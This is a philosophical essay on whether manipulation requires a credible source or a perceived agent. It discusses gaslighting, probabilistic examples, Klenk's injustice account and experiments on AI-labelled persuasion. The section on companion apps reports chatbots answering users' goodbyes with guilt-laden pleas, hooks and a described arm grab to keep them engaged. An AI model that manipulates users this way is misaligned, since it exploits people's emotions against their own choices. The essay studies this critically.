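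Moran argues that speech can't simply be evidence, because evidence, like Iago's handkerchief, loses its value when we learn that somebody planted it. Yet we go on believing what people tell us even though we know they say it to make us believe it. Graham replies that planted evidence is discredited because we suspect a frame-up, not merely because somebody left it on purpose. This seems right. Drivers know that somebody put up road signs to make them believe things, and they rely on the signs all the more because of it.

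Whoever is right about assurance, a speaker can manipulate someone without assuring them of anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Evelyn eavesdrops as your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, but her belief seems as well founded as yours. Benedick's friends take advantage of this in *Much Ado About Nothing* when they let him overhear them saying that Beatrice is in love with him. Benedick says he would suspect a trick if the white-bearded Leonato were not among the speakers. The trick therefore depends on Benedick finding Leonato credible, though Leonato never addresses him. So the credibility condition should require only that the target give weight to what a source says, not that she accept its assurance.

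### Bad reasons in disguise

Claudia Mills holds that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, which seems to support the view that the target must find the source credible. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) also quotes her as saying that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", and that a bad reason may move the target as well as a good one, or better. But a bad reason won't move the target if she sees that it is bad, so the disguise has to convince her.

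This establishes that she must give weight to the reason, but she can do that without giving weight to the person who offers it. Suppose a salesman tells a householder that nine out of ten burgled homes had no alarm. She thinks he is a crook, so she looks up the figure, finds that it is correct and buys an alarm. But nine out of ten homes in her town have no alarm, so the figure gives her no reason to think alarms prevent burglary. The salesman knew this and correctly counted on her not noticing.

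The salesman has offered her a bad reason disguised as a good one, just as Mills describes, but he has no credibility with her. The argument persuaded her on what she took to be its merits. Even if she gave weight to "what he said", she would have given it the same weight if she had found it on a scrap of paper. He therefore lacks standing, which is supposed to be a status that the source has in her eyes.

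Mills's account also covers only part of what people call manipulation. Noggle objects that it can't explain why anyone regards gerrymandering as manipulative, since redrawing electoral districts doesn't offer anybody any reason. Someone who doubts that gerrymandering manipulates voters can make the same point with nagging, which may wear a parent down without any argument.

### Gaslighting

Gaslighting is better evidence for the condition. The word comes from the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which Gregory tries to convince his wife, Paula, that she is losing her mind. He hides things and tells her she has mislaid them, and he persuades her that she only imagines the gaslights growing dim. Abramson (2024) examines gaslighting as a distinctive moral phenomenon in *On Gaslighting*. In a passage quoted in the *London Review of Books* essay *I Suppose I Must Have*, she explains that a gaslighter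 wants his target to see herself as he describes her, and isn't satisfied if only other people think she is wrong.

It is hard to see how anyone could gaslight a person without some authority over her view of herself. If a stranger on a tram had told Paula that she was losing her mind, she would probably have dismissed it. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* identifies four settings in which gaslighting typically occurs: domestic violence, other intimate relationships, families, and institutions (mainly workplaces). All involve an imbalance of power. Power isn't the same as credibility, though. An employer can humiliate an employee by forcing her to apologize for a mistake she knows she didn't make, but to gaslight her, he must get her to doubt her own memory.

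The gaslighter's authority may be modest, however, because he can also weaken the target's trust in herself. Suppose Paula begins with even odds on whether the lights have dimmed. Seeing them dim multiplies the odds in favour by 20, and her husband Gregory's denial divides them by 5. If she treats these as independent, she ends up at 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. After weeks of missing brooches she trusts her eyes less, so seeing the lights dim only doubles the odds. Gregory's denial carries the same weight as before, but it now leaves the odds at 2 to 5, or about 29%.

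If Paula had given her husband's denial no weight, the odds would have stayed at 2 to 1 in favour, and she would still have believed what she saw. The trick with the missing brooches also depends on her trusting him, since a more suspicious wife would have searched his desk. So gaslighting, at least as Abramson describes it, requires a credible source, but this doesn't settle whether manipulation in general does.

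### When the target expects a lie

Probability theory shows how a source can influence a target who thoroughly distrusts it. Suppose a collector thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a painting is genuine, and a dealer then tells her that it is. How much his claim should change her estimate depends on how likely she thinks he would be to make it if the painting were genuine and if it were not.

| How she sees the dealer | Chance he says it if the painting is genuine | Chance he says it if it is a fake | Her new probability that it is genuine |
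|---|---|---|---|
| Usually honest | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.79 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Usually lying | 0.2 | 0.8 | about 0.10 |

If she thinks he is usually honest, the chance that the painting is genuine and he calls it genuine is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The chance that it is a fake and he calls it genuine is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. Once he has called it genuine, her probability that it is should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If he would say it equally often either way, she learns nothing from his words and stays at 0.3. If she thinks he is usually lying, the two chances are 0.06 and 0.56, and her probability falls to about 0.10.

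The numbers describe how she treats the dealer's word, but she need not have estimated his reliability. Some theories of testimony require hearers to have reasons for thinking a speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony reports the objection that three-year-olds learn from their parents without having such reasons. Children that young are also easy to manipulate. A father who tells his daughter that the ice cream van plays music only when it has run out of ice cream relies on a trust she has never examined.

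The dealer can exploit the situation in the bottom row. Suppose he knows that the painting is genuine and wants it for himself. He also knows the collector believes that he keeps quiet about real finds and likes to see her waste money on fakes. So he tells her that the painting is genuine. She concludes that it is almost certainly a fake and doesn't bid. He has manipulated her by telling her the truth, and her distrust made this possible.

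In Moran's terms, the collector refuses the dealer's assurance but uses his words as an instrument, like a thermometer she knows is wired backwards. If finding a source credible means believing what it says, the auction is a counterexample to the credibility condition. If it means only being influenced by what the source says, in one direction or the other, the case meets the condition, but only because a notorious liar then counts as credible.

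To be safe from the dealer, the collector would have to treat him as uninformative and stay at 0.3. This is harder than disbelieving him, and she would also learn nothing from him when he was honest. If she tries to outguess him instead, the guessing may never end. Freud retells a joke about a man who says he is travelling to Cracow. His companion calls him a liar, because the man said Cracow to make him think of Lemberg, when he really is going to Cracow.

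People also use "reverse psychology" for tricks that don't depend on distrust. Brer Rabbit begs the fox not to throw him into the briar patch. The fox believes that the rabbit dreads the briars and throws him in out of spite, and the rabbit, who grew up among briars, runs away. The trick would have failed if the fox had doubted the rabbit's word, so the case doesn't count against the credibility condition.

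### Influence that requires no belief

In the cases so far, the target forms a belief by considering what someone says, but many influences don't work like that. A man may give no weight to a jingle's claim that a cough remedy works and still pick that brand from the shelf because, after hearing the jingle two hundred times, he recognizes no other name.

Vivid images can influence people in a similar way. During the 1964 US presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran an advertisement in which a small child counts the petals of a daisy just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, is likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle notes that people often cite the advertisement as an example of manipulation, although its purpose was obvious. A viewer could dismiss the insinuation as campaign propaganda and still be thinking of the explosion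 when she votes. If her fear of nuclear war then outweighs matters she considers more important, the advertisement has influenced her by making that fear salient rather than by convincing her that Goldwater was dangerous.

Some experimental evidence suggests that images can influence people's beliefs even when they aren't credible. *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* describes three experiments in which researchers showed people altered photographs of public events. In one, a written disclaimer warned some participants about the photographs, and in the other two the researchers made some of the alterations deliberately clumsy. The photographs had small effects on what some participants believed about the events, and obviously fake ones had comparable effects. The researchers suggest that a picture can make an event feel familiar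 or easier to imagine even when people know it isn't authentic. Since the effects were small and limited to some participants, they don't show that credibility is unimportant.

A defender of the condition could answer that these participants must have given the photographs some weight, or their beliefs would not have changed. But if being influenced by something counts as giving it weight, then everything that influences a person satisfies the condition, including a drug in her coffee. The condition is substantive only if a person can be influenced by something she regards as worthless.

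Defaults can influence some people through their trust in the source and others without it. Suppose an airline's website ticks the box for travel insurance in advance. Some passengers may take the tick as a recommendation, and they would untick the box if they thought the airline's advice was worthless. Others leave it ticked because they don't notice it or can't be bothered to find out what it is for, and they end up with the insurance however little they trust the airline.

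Pressure requires the target to believe that the source will do what it threatens. Game theorists call a threat credible if the person who makes it would have reason to carry it out, which has little to do with his honesty. A man who lies constantly about money and his whereabouts can still emotionally blackmail his sister if he has sulked for a week every time she has refused him. He doesn't have to say anything, because she knows from last time what follows a slammed door.

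In some cases a source can manipulate a target who disbelieves it entirely. Joel Rudinow describes a malingerer who warns a psychiatric hospital's admitting officer that he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that she will have to take him. He later gets in by fooling the police. The officer has every reason to think he is faking, but she admits him. Readers who share Noggle's doubt that this is manipulation can rely instead on the case of the sulking brother, which supports a similar point.

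### The rigged fuel gauge

A used-car dealer wants to sell a car that burns far too much petrol, so he alters the fuel gauge to make the needle fall slowly whatever the car is like. The buyer has heard about this dealer and ignores everything he says, but takes the car on a long drive and watches the gauge. Before the drive, he thought there was a 0.3 chance that the car was economical. He thinks the needle would fall as little as it does with probability 0.9 if the car is economical and 0.1 if it isn't. So he raises his estimate to about 0.79, just as the collector would have done on the word of an honest dealer, and buys the car.

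Unless planted evidence counts only as deception, the dealer has manipulated the buyer even though the buyer doesn't find him credible. The buyer's distrust helped the dealer, because it led the buyer to rely on the gauge. The buyer finds the gauge credible, with good reason. Engineers design fuel gauges to make drivers believe things about their tanks, but that is no more reason to distrust a gauge than to distrust a road sign. The buyer is wrong only about who last adjusted this gauge and why.

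A defender of the credibility condition might therefore revise it to require only that the target give weight to something, not necessarily to the manipulator. The revised condition fits the gauge, the handkerchief and the householder's burglary figure, but not the jingle or the ticked box, which can work on people who give no weight to anything the company says or shows. Giving weight to the gauge also isn't enough for manipulation. If corrosion had slowed the needle without anyone's knowledge, the buyer would have believed it just as firmly and paid just as much, but nobody would have manipulated him.

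The condition that remains is much narrower. A source needs credibility when it influences people by testimony, that is, by getting them to believe something on its word. This is close to a truism, because believing something on a source's word already involves giving weight to that word. The auction is not an exception, since the collector takes nothing on the dealer's word and treats what he says only as evidence of what he is up to. But the condition explains why some manipulators take so much trouble over how they appear. The swindler in Noggle's example poses as a policeman because his victim would not withdraw her life savings for a stranger. The car dealer, whom nobody believes, can't use that method, so he alters the gauge.

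## Does influence weaken when people know that no person is behind it?

The verdicts on Irving's ten tactics rested on guesses about how Tonya would react if a leaflet or a photograph took his place. Researchers can replace some of these guesses with experiments that give two groups the same message and tell only one that a person wrote it. If both groups change their minds equally, the belief in a human author probably had little effect.

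Such a result can't settle whether the message was manipulative. Most of the studies measure persuasion, and several use evidence-filled messages that hardly anyone would call manipulative. But the best support for the attribution condition came from cases of guilt-tripping and sulking, which seem to work only on people who see a mind behind them. Experiments can test that causal claim.

### Politeness to computers

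In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning parts of the user's sentences into replies. Weizenbaum was surprised by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with it (quoted in Krook 2025, *Manipulation and the AI Act*). He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. She can hardly have thought that a person was writing the replies. She may have treated the program as a confidant anyway, but her request doesn't establish this, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

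In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues studied such reactions in experiments. In one, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer is the one asking for the rating, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer.

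In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this experiment and similar ones in which people returned computers' favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. They concluded that people follow social rules with computers out of habit, even though they know a machine doesn't warrant such treatment. Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that participants thought of computers as human.

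If they were right, people can respond to something as they would to an agent without believing that it is one, so it matters whether the attribution condition requires the belief or the response. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine should remove the belief but may leave the response intact. If the influence persists after they are told, that is evidence that it didn't need the belief, but much weaker evidence that it didn't need the response.

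The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script closely. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. In the early 1990s, even people who used a computer every day mostly used it for email and word processing, and had never used one that displayed praise for its own performance.

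A simpler explanation is that the original result was partly luck. It came from about 20 students, and the gap between the two groups was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of effect. The replication isn't decisive either, because its sample was too small to detect a slight difference reliably. Heyselaar also points out that people now expect computers to share data, so her participants may have been polite on both machines.

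Neither study is much evidence about chatbots, which converse far more fluently than a desktop tutor. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because they are newer and give richer social cues. However, *One size fits all?* reports that in a test of everyday considerateness adapted for robots, participants were less considerate to robots than people are to one another. People evidently do respond socially to machines, but these responses may not be automatic or as strong as their responses to other people.

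### Changing the name of the author

The most direct test keeps a message the same and changes only its stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

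Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). Most people believed the labels. When the researchers left out those who didn't, the gap grew to 1.82 points, and its confidence interval barely included zero.

So believing that the author was human might have added two or three points, which would be a substantial share of the total. But readers plainly didn't need that belief to be persuaded. The study is less informative about manipulation, because the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about the author may weaken a message less than usual when its style is factual. Both labels also described the author as an expert, so readers had some reason to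 find either one credible.

Other studies of such labels disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, the AI label lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their willingness to use its advice. The second result is a reason not to rely on ratings, since people may think less of a source and still be influenced by it.

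Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against that belief in a two-round conversation. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the AI or "expert" label nor whether the model wrote in a human-like style made a significant difference.

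The label "expert" only implied a human, and it didn't convince everyone. Among participants given that label, 45% later wrote something clearly showing they had taken their partner for a person, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues found no difference in belief change between those who thought they had talked to a person and those who suspected an AI. They also report a Bayes factor of over 500,000 in favour of no effect, but this compares a model containing the label, the writing style and all their interactions with a model containing none of them, so it doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone.

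### A human advantage, and what might explain it

A similar experiment published in August 2026 found that the label did matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A control group talked to the model about the fire service. The researchers told one treatment group that their partner was an AI, and the other that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. For the second group, they added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human identities believable.

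Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points in the AI-label group and 13 in the human-label group, and rose by almost 1 point in the control group. The difference between the two labels was 5.88 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. Compared with the control group, the conversation therefore kept a little over half of its effect when people knew they were talking to an AI.

The true difference may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 182, but they applied no such test to the AI-label group. The people who saw through the deception may well have been harder to persuade in general. Including them would have reduced the difference to about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to about 1.7 points if they had not changed their minds at all.

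Even if the whole difference is real, it may have little to do with agency. Participants regarded the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and in the researchers' statistical analysis this perception, which is a matter of credibility, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Ballot and colleagues also asked people who knew they were talking to an AI about its agency, including whether it could have chosen not to respond as it did. The amount of agency people attributed to the AI had almost no correlation with how much their beliefs changed (0.02).

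That correlation comes from only 185 people, whose views about the AI's agency weren't randomly assigned. But it points to a weakness in all these experiments. Telling people that a source is human changes several of their beliefs at once, including beliefs about its competence, motives and social standing, and people who are told that it is an AI can still think it has aims. The attribution condition is about whether people take the source for an agent, and a label that only distinguishes humans from machines doesn't settle that.

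In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot labelled either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" asked 790 people to give some of their $2 payment to a children's charity. Overall, about 45% gave something. The odds of giving were about one and a half times as high among people who thought they were talking to a human. This result is sometimes taken as evidence that people must believe a source is human for it to influence them.

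But the label hardly affected whether people thought Jessie was human. About 34% of those who saw "Jessie" took it for a human, and so did 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)". The higher odds of donating therefore come from comparing people who reached different conclusions, and the conversation itself could have caused both the conclusion and the donation. This early chatbot often misunderstood its users. Someone whose conversation went smoothly had more reason both to think that Jessie was human and to like her. One participant concluded that Jessie was a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly", which could also put people off donating.

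Shi and colleagues also looked only at people who believed the label they saw, and found that the bot label reduced donations. This doesn't solve the problem, because the people who believed "Jessie" was human may have differed from those who believed "Jessie (bot)" was a bot.

One smaller finding bears more directly on pressure. Participants named an amount during the conversation and then entered their real donation in private. Those who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to enter a different amount. The researchers suggest that people promised more to look generous to another person. If so, belief in a human audience affected what people said to Jessie more than what they did afterwards. The analysis again covers only people who believed the label, so this is only a suggestion worth testing.

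### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Commercial companion apps provide a test closer to ordinary manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how such apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of farewells received a reply that they classified as emotionally manipulative. The sixth app, designed for mental wellbeing, produced no such replies.

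They then recruited 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie (a different program from the charity bot). Everyone knew that it was an AI. After a participant said goodbye, the program gave one of six replies, and the participant could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds before leaving | Average further messages | Share of polite responses among those who wrote again |
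|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 | Not examined |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 22% |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 44% |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 39% |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 55% |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 54% |

All five replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. To find out why, the researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer. Many angry responses were brief protests. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

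The hint worked best, and it is also the reply that depends least on people taking its source for an agent. They need only expect something interesting to follow, as they do when a television episode ends on a cliffhanger. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on the little familiarity that ten more minutes could add.

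The plea seems designed to make people feel guilty, and they did stay longer, but apparently not out of guilt. We would expect this if people feel guilty only when they believe they are letting somebody down. But De Freitas and colleagues suggest another explanation. Guilt usually arises in close relationships, and these people had known Jessie for fifteen minutes. A human stranger who begged them not to leave might not have made them feel guilty either.

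Many participants nonetheless behaved as though Jessie had feelings. One answered its repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough." When the program described grabbing another participant's arm, that person offered to talk again that evening. These replies are better evidence than ratings of a desktop computer that people respond socially to a program they don't believe is a person. But they don't establish that politeness kept people there. The researchers classified responses only from people who had already written again, and three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave, so politeness may have affected how they left more than whether they did.

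The times are also hard to interpret, because the friendly farewell closed the conversation while the other replies left something to answer. A harmless question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might have kept people just as long, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the delay came from pressure or curiosity. Participants also reported their feelings after they had left, so someone who had sent four more messages might have inferred from this that she had been curious.

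In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a written exchange between a user and an AI companion. Readers rated each of the five replies tested as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A defender of the agency condition can object that readers had the app's owner in mind, since the instructions mentioned the fictional company that made it. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does count against the idea that people ordinarily call something manipulative only when they see another person at the other end of the conversation.

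### The missing experiment

None of these studies bears on whether a manipulator needs intentions, because the researchers varied what participants believed about the source, or what it wrote to them, but never whether the source was a person or a program. The evidence concerns standing, and it is stronger for credibility than for agency. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the result about neutrality. Of two treatments that led people to see a language model as politically biased, the stronger reduced how persuasive they found it by 0.31 standard deviations. This fits the narrow version of the credibility condition, which applies to influence by testimony. It doesn't support the broader version, since Jessie's hint could keep people in the conversation even if they believed nothing Jessie had told them.

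The experiments give good evidence that argument can influence people who don't believe a person is behind it, and some evidence that hooks and pleas can too. They don't show whether guilt can. Nobody in the companion-app study received the same plea from someone they believed was human, so we don't know whether knowing that Jessie was an AI weakened its effect.

A better experiment would begin with several weeks of conversation, so that guilt had time to develop. The chat partner would then ask for a sacrifice, such as a free evening, and say that it would feel let down by a refusal. Half the participants would believe that the partner was a person, and half would know that it was a program. Other participants would get a good reason for the same request, with no mention of disappointment. The comparison would show whether knowing about the program weakens a guilt trip more than it weakens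 an argument. The researchers would have to keep everyone in the analysis, including those who realized that the supposed person was a program.

The experiment should also vary the response separately from the belief. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* uses a suitable design, in which a health adviser has more or fewer human-like features while participants know throughout that it is an AI. However, a user who feels guilty towards a chatbot may really be thinking of the people who made it, just as the sister in the photograph example feels guilty towards her mother. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested a similar possibility by giving everyone an identical session and telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers.

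If the guilt trip failed on everyone who knew it came from a program, while the good reason still moved them, guilt would seem to require believing that there is somebody to let down. If the guilt trip worked on these people only when the program seemed human, responding to it as a person would be enough for guilt, even without that belief.

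## Does it matter to the person influenced whether an agent is behind it?

Suppose a guilt trip does work on people who know that a program is behind it. Someone who gives up her free evening loses it whether a person or a program asked, but she might still want to know which it was. Two philosophical debates start from the perspective of the person influenced. One is about what it takes to be manipulated, and the other is about whether a person is less free when someone else has altered her mind than when it changed by accident.

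### What an injustice explains

Klenk holds that behaviour is manipulated "if and only if and because" an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. He uses "behaviour" for beliefs, desires and feelings as well as actions, and an injustice here is the violation of a right or entitlement. The word "because" means that the injustice makes the behaviour manipulated, as it does Othello's belief, and isn't just a reliable sign of manipulation. The definition mentions neither the source's intentions nor the target's view of the source.

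Klenk reaches this view by elimination. Since Othello's belief could be true and still be manipulated, the fault must lie in how he came to hold it. But Klenk doesn't count every faulty way of coming to a belief as manipulation. He thinks that if a nightmare or the onset of insanity had convinced Othello, Othello's behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated, because no injustice would have explained it. Klenk's cyborg Iago example rests on the same reasoning. If the wrong lies in how Othello is treated, it shouldn't matter what Iago is made of.

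It is hard, however, to judge the nightmare and the cyborg differently. Klenk compares the cyborg to Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina*, who feigns love for a programmer so that he will help her escape. Most viewers think Ava has a plan, and they may judge for that reason that she wrongs the programmer. But if the cyborg has no plans and produces random sentences that happen to sound like hints about Cassio, Othello's belief looks much more like the result of a nightmare. To treat the two cases differently, Klenk has to explain how something without a mind can be part of an injustice.

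### Injustice without a culprit

Klenk's explanation relies on Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't make sense of their own experiences because their group has had too little say in shaping shared concepts. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have had no better word for it than "flirting". Individuals may have helped create this gap long before. But Klenk argues that it can persist without anyone perpetuating it, and that we can explain its effects today without referring to those earlier people.

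The example shows that an injustice can exist without a culprit, but not that it can exist without any agents. The missing phrase was an injustice because a society had excluded women from public discussion and could have included them. If a stroke had taken the same words from one woman, that would have been a misfortune rather than an injustice. Similarly, the cyborg can be part of an injustice if somebody, such as its maker, had a duty to Othello to prevent the deception. If nobody had that duty, it is hard to see which of his rights has been violated. Klenk's view therefore doesn't require the source of the influence to be an agent, but it probably does require agents in the background.

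### Enoch on oppression

The idea that injustice can spoil a mental state comes from Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). Enoch discusses adaptive preferences, which people form because the alternatives are unavailable. His central example is a woman in a patriarchal society who prefers to go hungry so that the men in her family can eat more. She endorses this preference completely, but Enoch thinks it still isn't fully hers, and that acting on it makes her "more like a pawn in someone else's game" than the author of her own life.

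Enoch concludes that the woman's preference is less than autonomous because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. Inner conflict can't be the explanation, because she has none. The content of her preference can't explain it either, since a woman might give up food out of pure love in a society where nobody expected it. By contrast, the fox in the fable, who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach, has suffered no wrong. Enoch adds that this would change if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had taken them away because he needed the story.

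Klenk believes that Enoch has in effect analysed manipulation. He cites Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, who came to see her husband's abuse as a normal part of a woman's life, and says that she seems manipulated. Enoch is more cautious, saying it isn't clear in what sense deeply oppressed people are necessarily coerced or manipulated. Enoch's claim is also weaker than Klenk's. He treats injustice as only one way for a preference to fall short of autonomy, and he allows that people can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by endorsing it once they understand where it came from. Even if Enoch is right about the hungry woman, it doesn't follow that injustice defines manipulation.

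### The hostage who loves the piano

Both philosophers need to limit what counts as an explanation. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was an injustice, and without it he would never have taken up the piano, but his love of it seems as autonomous as anyone else's. Enoch says that the preference has to be sensitive to the injustice as such. Klenk, who retells the story, says that the hostage would have developed the same passion without the injustice in similar circumstances, such as being snowed in for a winter in a hut with a piano.

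But Othello's belief fails the same test. Suppose that Cassio finds the handkerchief by chance and that an honest but mistaken ensign tells Othello what he has seen. Othello would probably have reached the same conclusion without anyone wronging him. If we instead remove the injustice and everything it led to, Othello would have gone on trusting Desdemona, but the hostage would also never have touched the piano. The two cases get the same result on either test, but Klenk needs them to differ.

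Enoch admits that he has no full account of the right kind of causal link and relies on the fact that we often recognize a deviant one when we see it. This omission is reasonable in a partial account of autonomy, but it would leave a much bigger gap in a definition of manipulation.

Suppose corrupt officials steal a village's school budget, and a man who grows up there never learns any biology and believes that antibiotics cure colds. An injustice explains his belief about as well as it explains Vasanti's view of marriage. He has been deprived of an education, but it would be odd to say that anyone or anything had manipulated him. Klenk could reply that the man would have been just as ignorant if a landslide had destroyed the school. But that reply uses the piano test again, and Othello's belief doesn't pass it.

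Enoch considers someone who has learned through hardship to want very little. His modest preferences are less than autonomous if the hardship was unjust, but may be fully autonomous if it wasn't and he is at peace with them. Arguably, two equally poor people with the same wishes could differ in this way, because autonomy concerns whose life someone is living. It is less plausible that one has been manipulated and the other hasn't.

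Langdon Winner described underpasses built so low that they kept certain classes of people away from places of recreation. Klenk himself accepts the surprising result that citizens who can't reach the public beach for this reason are being manipulated by the architecture of their city. But a woman who stays at home because her bus can't fit through the underpass fully understands her situation.

Some responses to injustice are also entirely appropriate. A cleaner becomes angry when her employer withholds her wages. Her anger depends on the injustice itself, since she wouldn't be angry if she had agreed to work for nothing, yet her employer hasn't manipulated her into it. Klenk discusses a man who wants to be thanked after someone wrongly withholds gratitude, and replies that the man probably had this desire all along, but the cleaner's anger is new.

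Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, raises a similar problem for Enoch. A gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't stop street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to value their shared work so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression has shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it nonautonomous, and it would be stranger still to call them manipulated.

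One could repair the definition by requiring the injustice to lie in how the influence works on a person's mind. Iago wrongs Othello by how he leads him to his belief. The kidnapper wrongs the hostage by locking her up, not by how he gives her a taste for music, so his case no longer counts as manipulation. Neither do the village, the wages and the underpass. But a mugging still does, since a mugger wrongs his victim by how he gets her to hand over her purse. The definition would therefore need a separate account of how manipulation differs from coercion.

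### Small wrongs and circles

Manipulation also may not always involve an injustice. People sulk to get a partner's attention, and volunteers sometimes agree to let psychologists manipulate them in an experiment. Klenk replies that the injustice can be minor, even trivial. The interrogator who plays on Tonya's feelings to find her bomb is a harder case, because Tonya seems to have no legitimate complaint. Klenk could borrow Enoch's claim that an injustice still counts when other considerations outweigh it. The interrogator might then wrong Tonya slightly while doing what he ought to do.

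Nathan Wildman put a different objection to Klenk. In his example, Iago and Othello are playing chess, and Iago makes moves that suggest he will attack on the queen's side. Othello strengthens the wrong part of the board and loses. Iago has done nothing wrong, though some people would say he manipulated Othello. Klenk answers that Othello was perhaps fooled or duped but not manipulated, because Iago kept to the rules and nothing in the game requires players to care about each other's reasons.

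The account also looks circular when the injustice is itself manipulation. If Iago wrongs Othello by manipulating him, it seems uninformative to say that Othello is manipulated because Iago wrongs him. Klenk avoids an outright circle by defining the manipulator's behaviour separately, as indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons. He must still explain why this indifference wrongs Othello without appealing to Othello's being manipulated. Enoch accepts a parallel restriction: the injustice can't consist in the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. Klenk appeals to norms that require people to attend to one another's reasons, which meets the requirement if there are such norms. But his account of the target then depends, in ordinary cases, on an account of the manipulator.

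Pettigrew describes a circle that is harder to break. In an imaginary society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward self-interest. Both sexes come to want what is on offer, in moderation, and both get it. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether something is wrong with how people formed their preferences, but on Enoch's view, that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

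Klenk faces the same difficulty with a company that shapes its customers' tastes and then satisfies them exactly. Perhaps the customers have a complaint only if the company manipulated them, but on his account it manipulated them only if they have a complaint. He could break the circle by starting from rights that aren't defined in terms of manipulation, such as a right not to be lied to. But a company can change people's habits and moods without telling them anything false.

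### Asking people why

Klenk's last argument draws on an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock in 2021. They showed people short stories containing paradigm cases of manipulation, including Othello's, and asked about the effect on the target. Participants could answer that the target was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced, four options the researchers took from the philosophical debate. According to Klenk, who reports no figures, participants agreed that the stories were examples of manipulation but disagreed significantly about the underlying condition.

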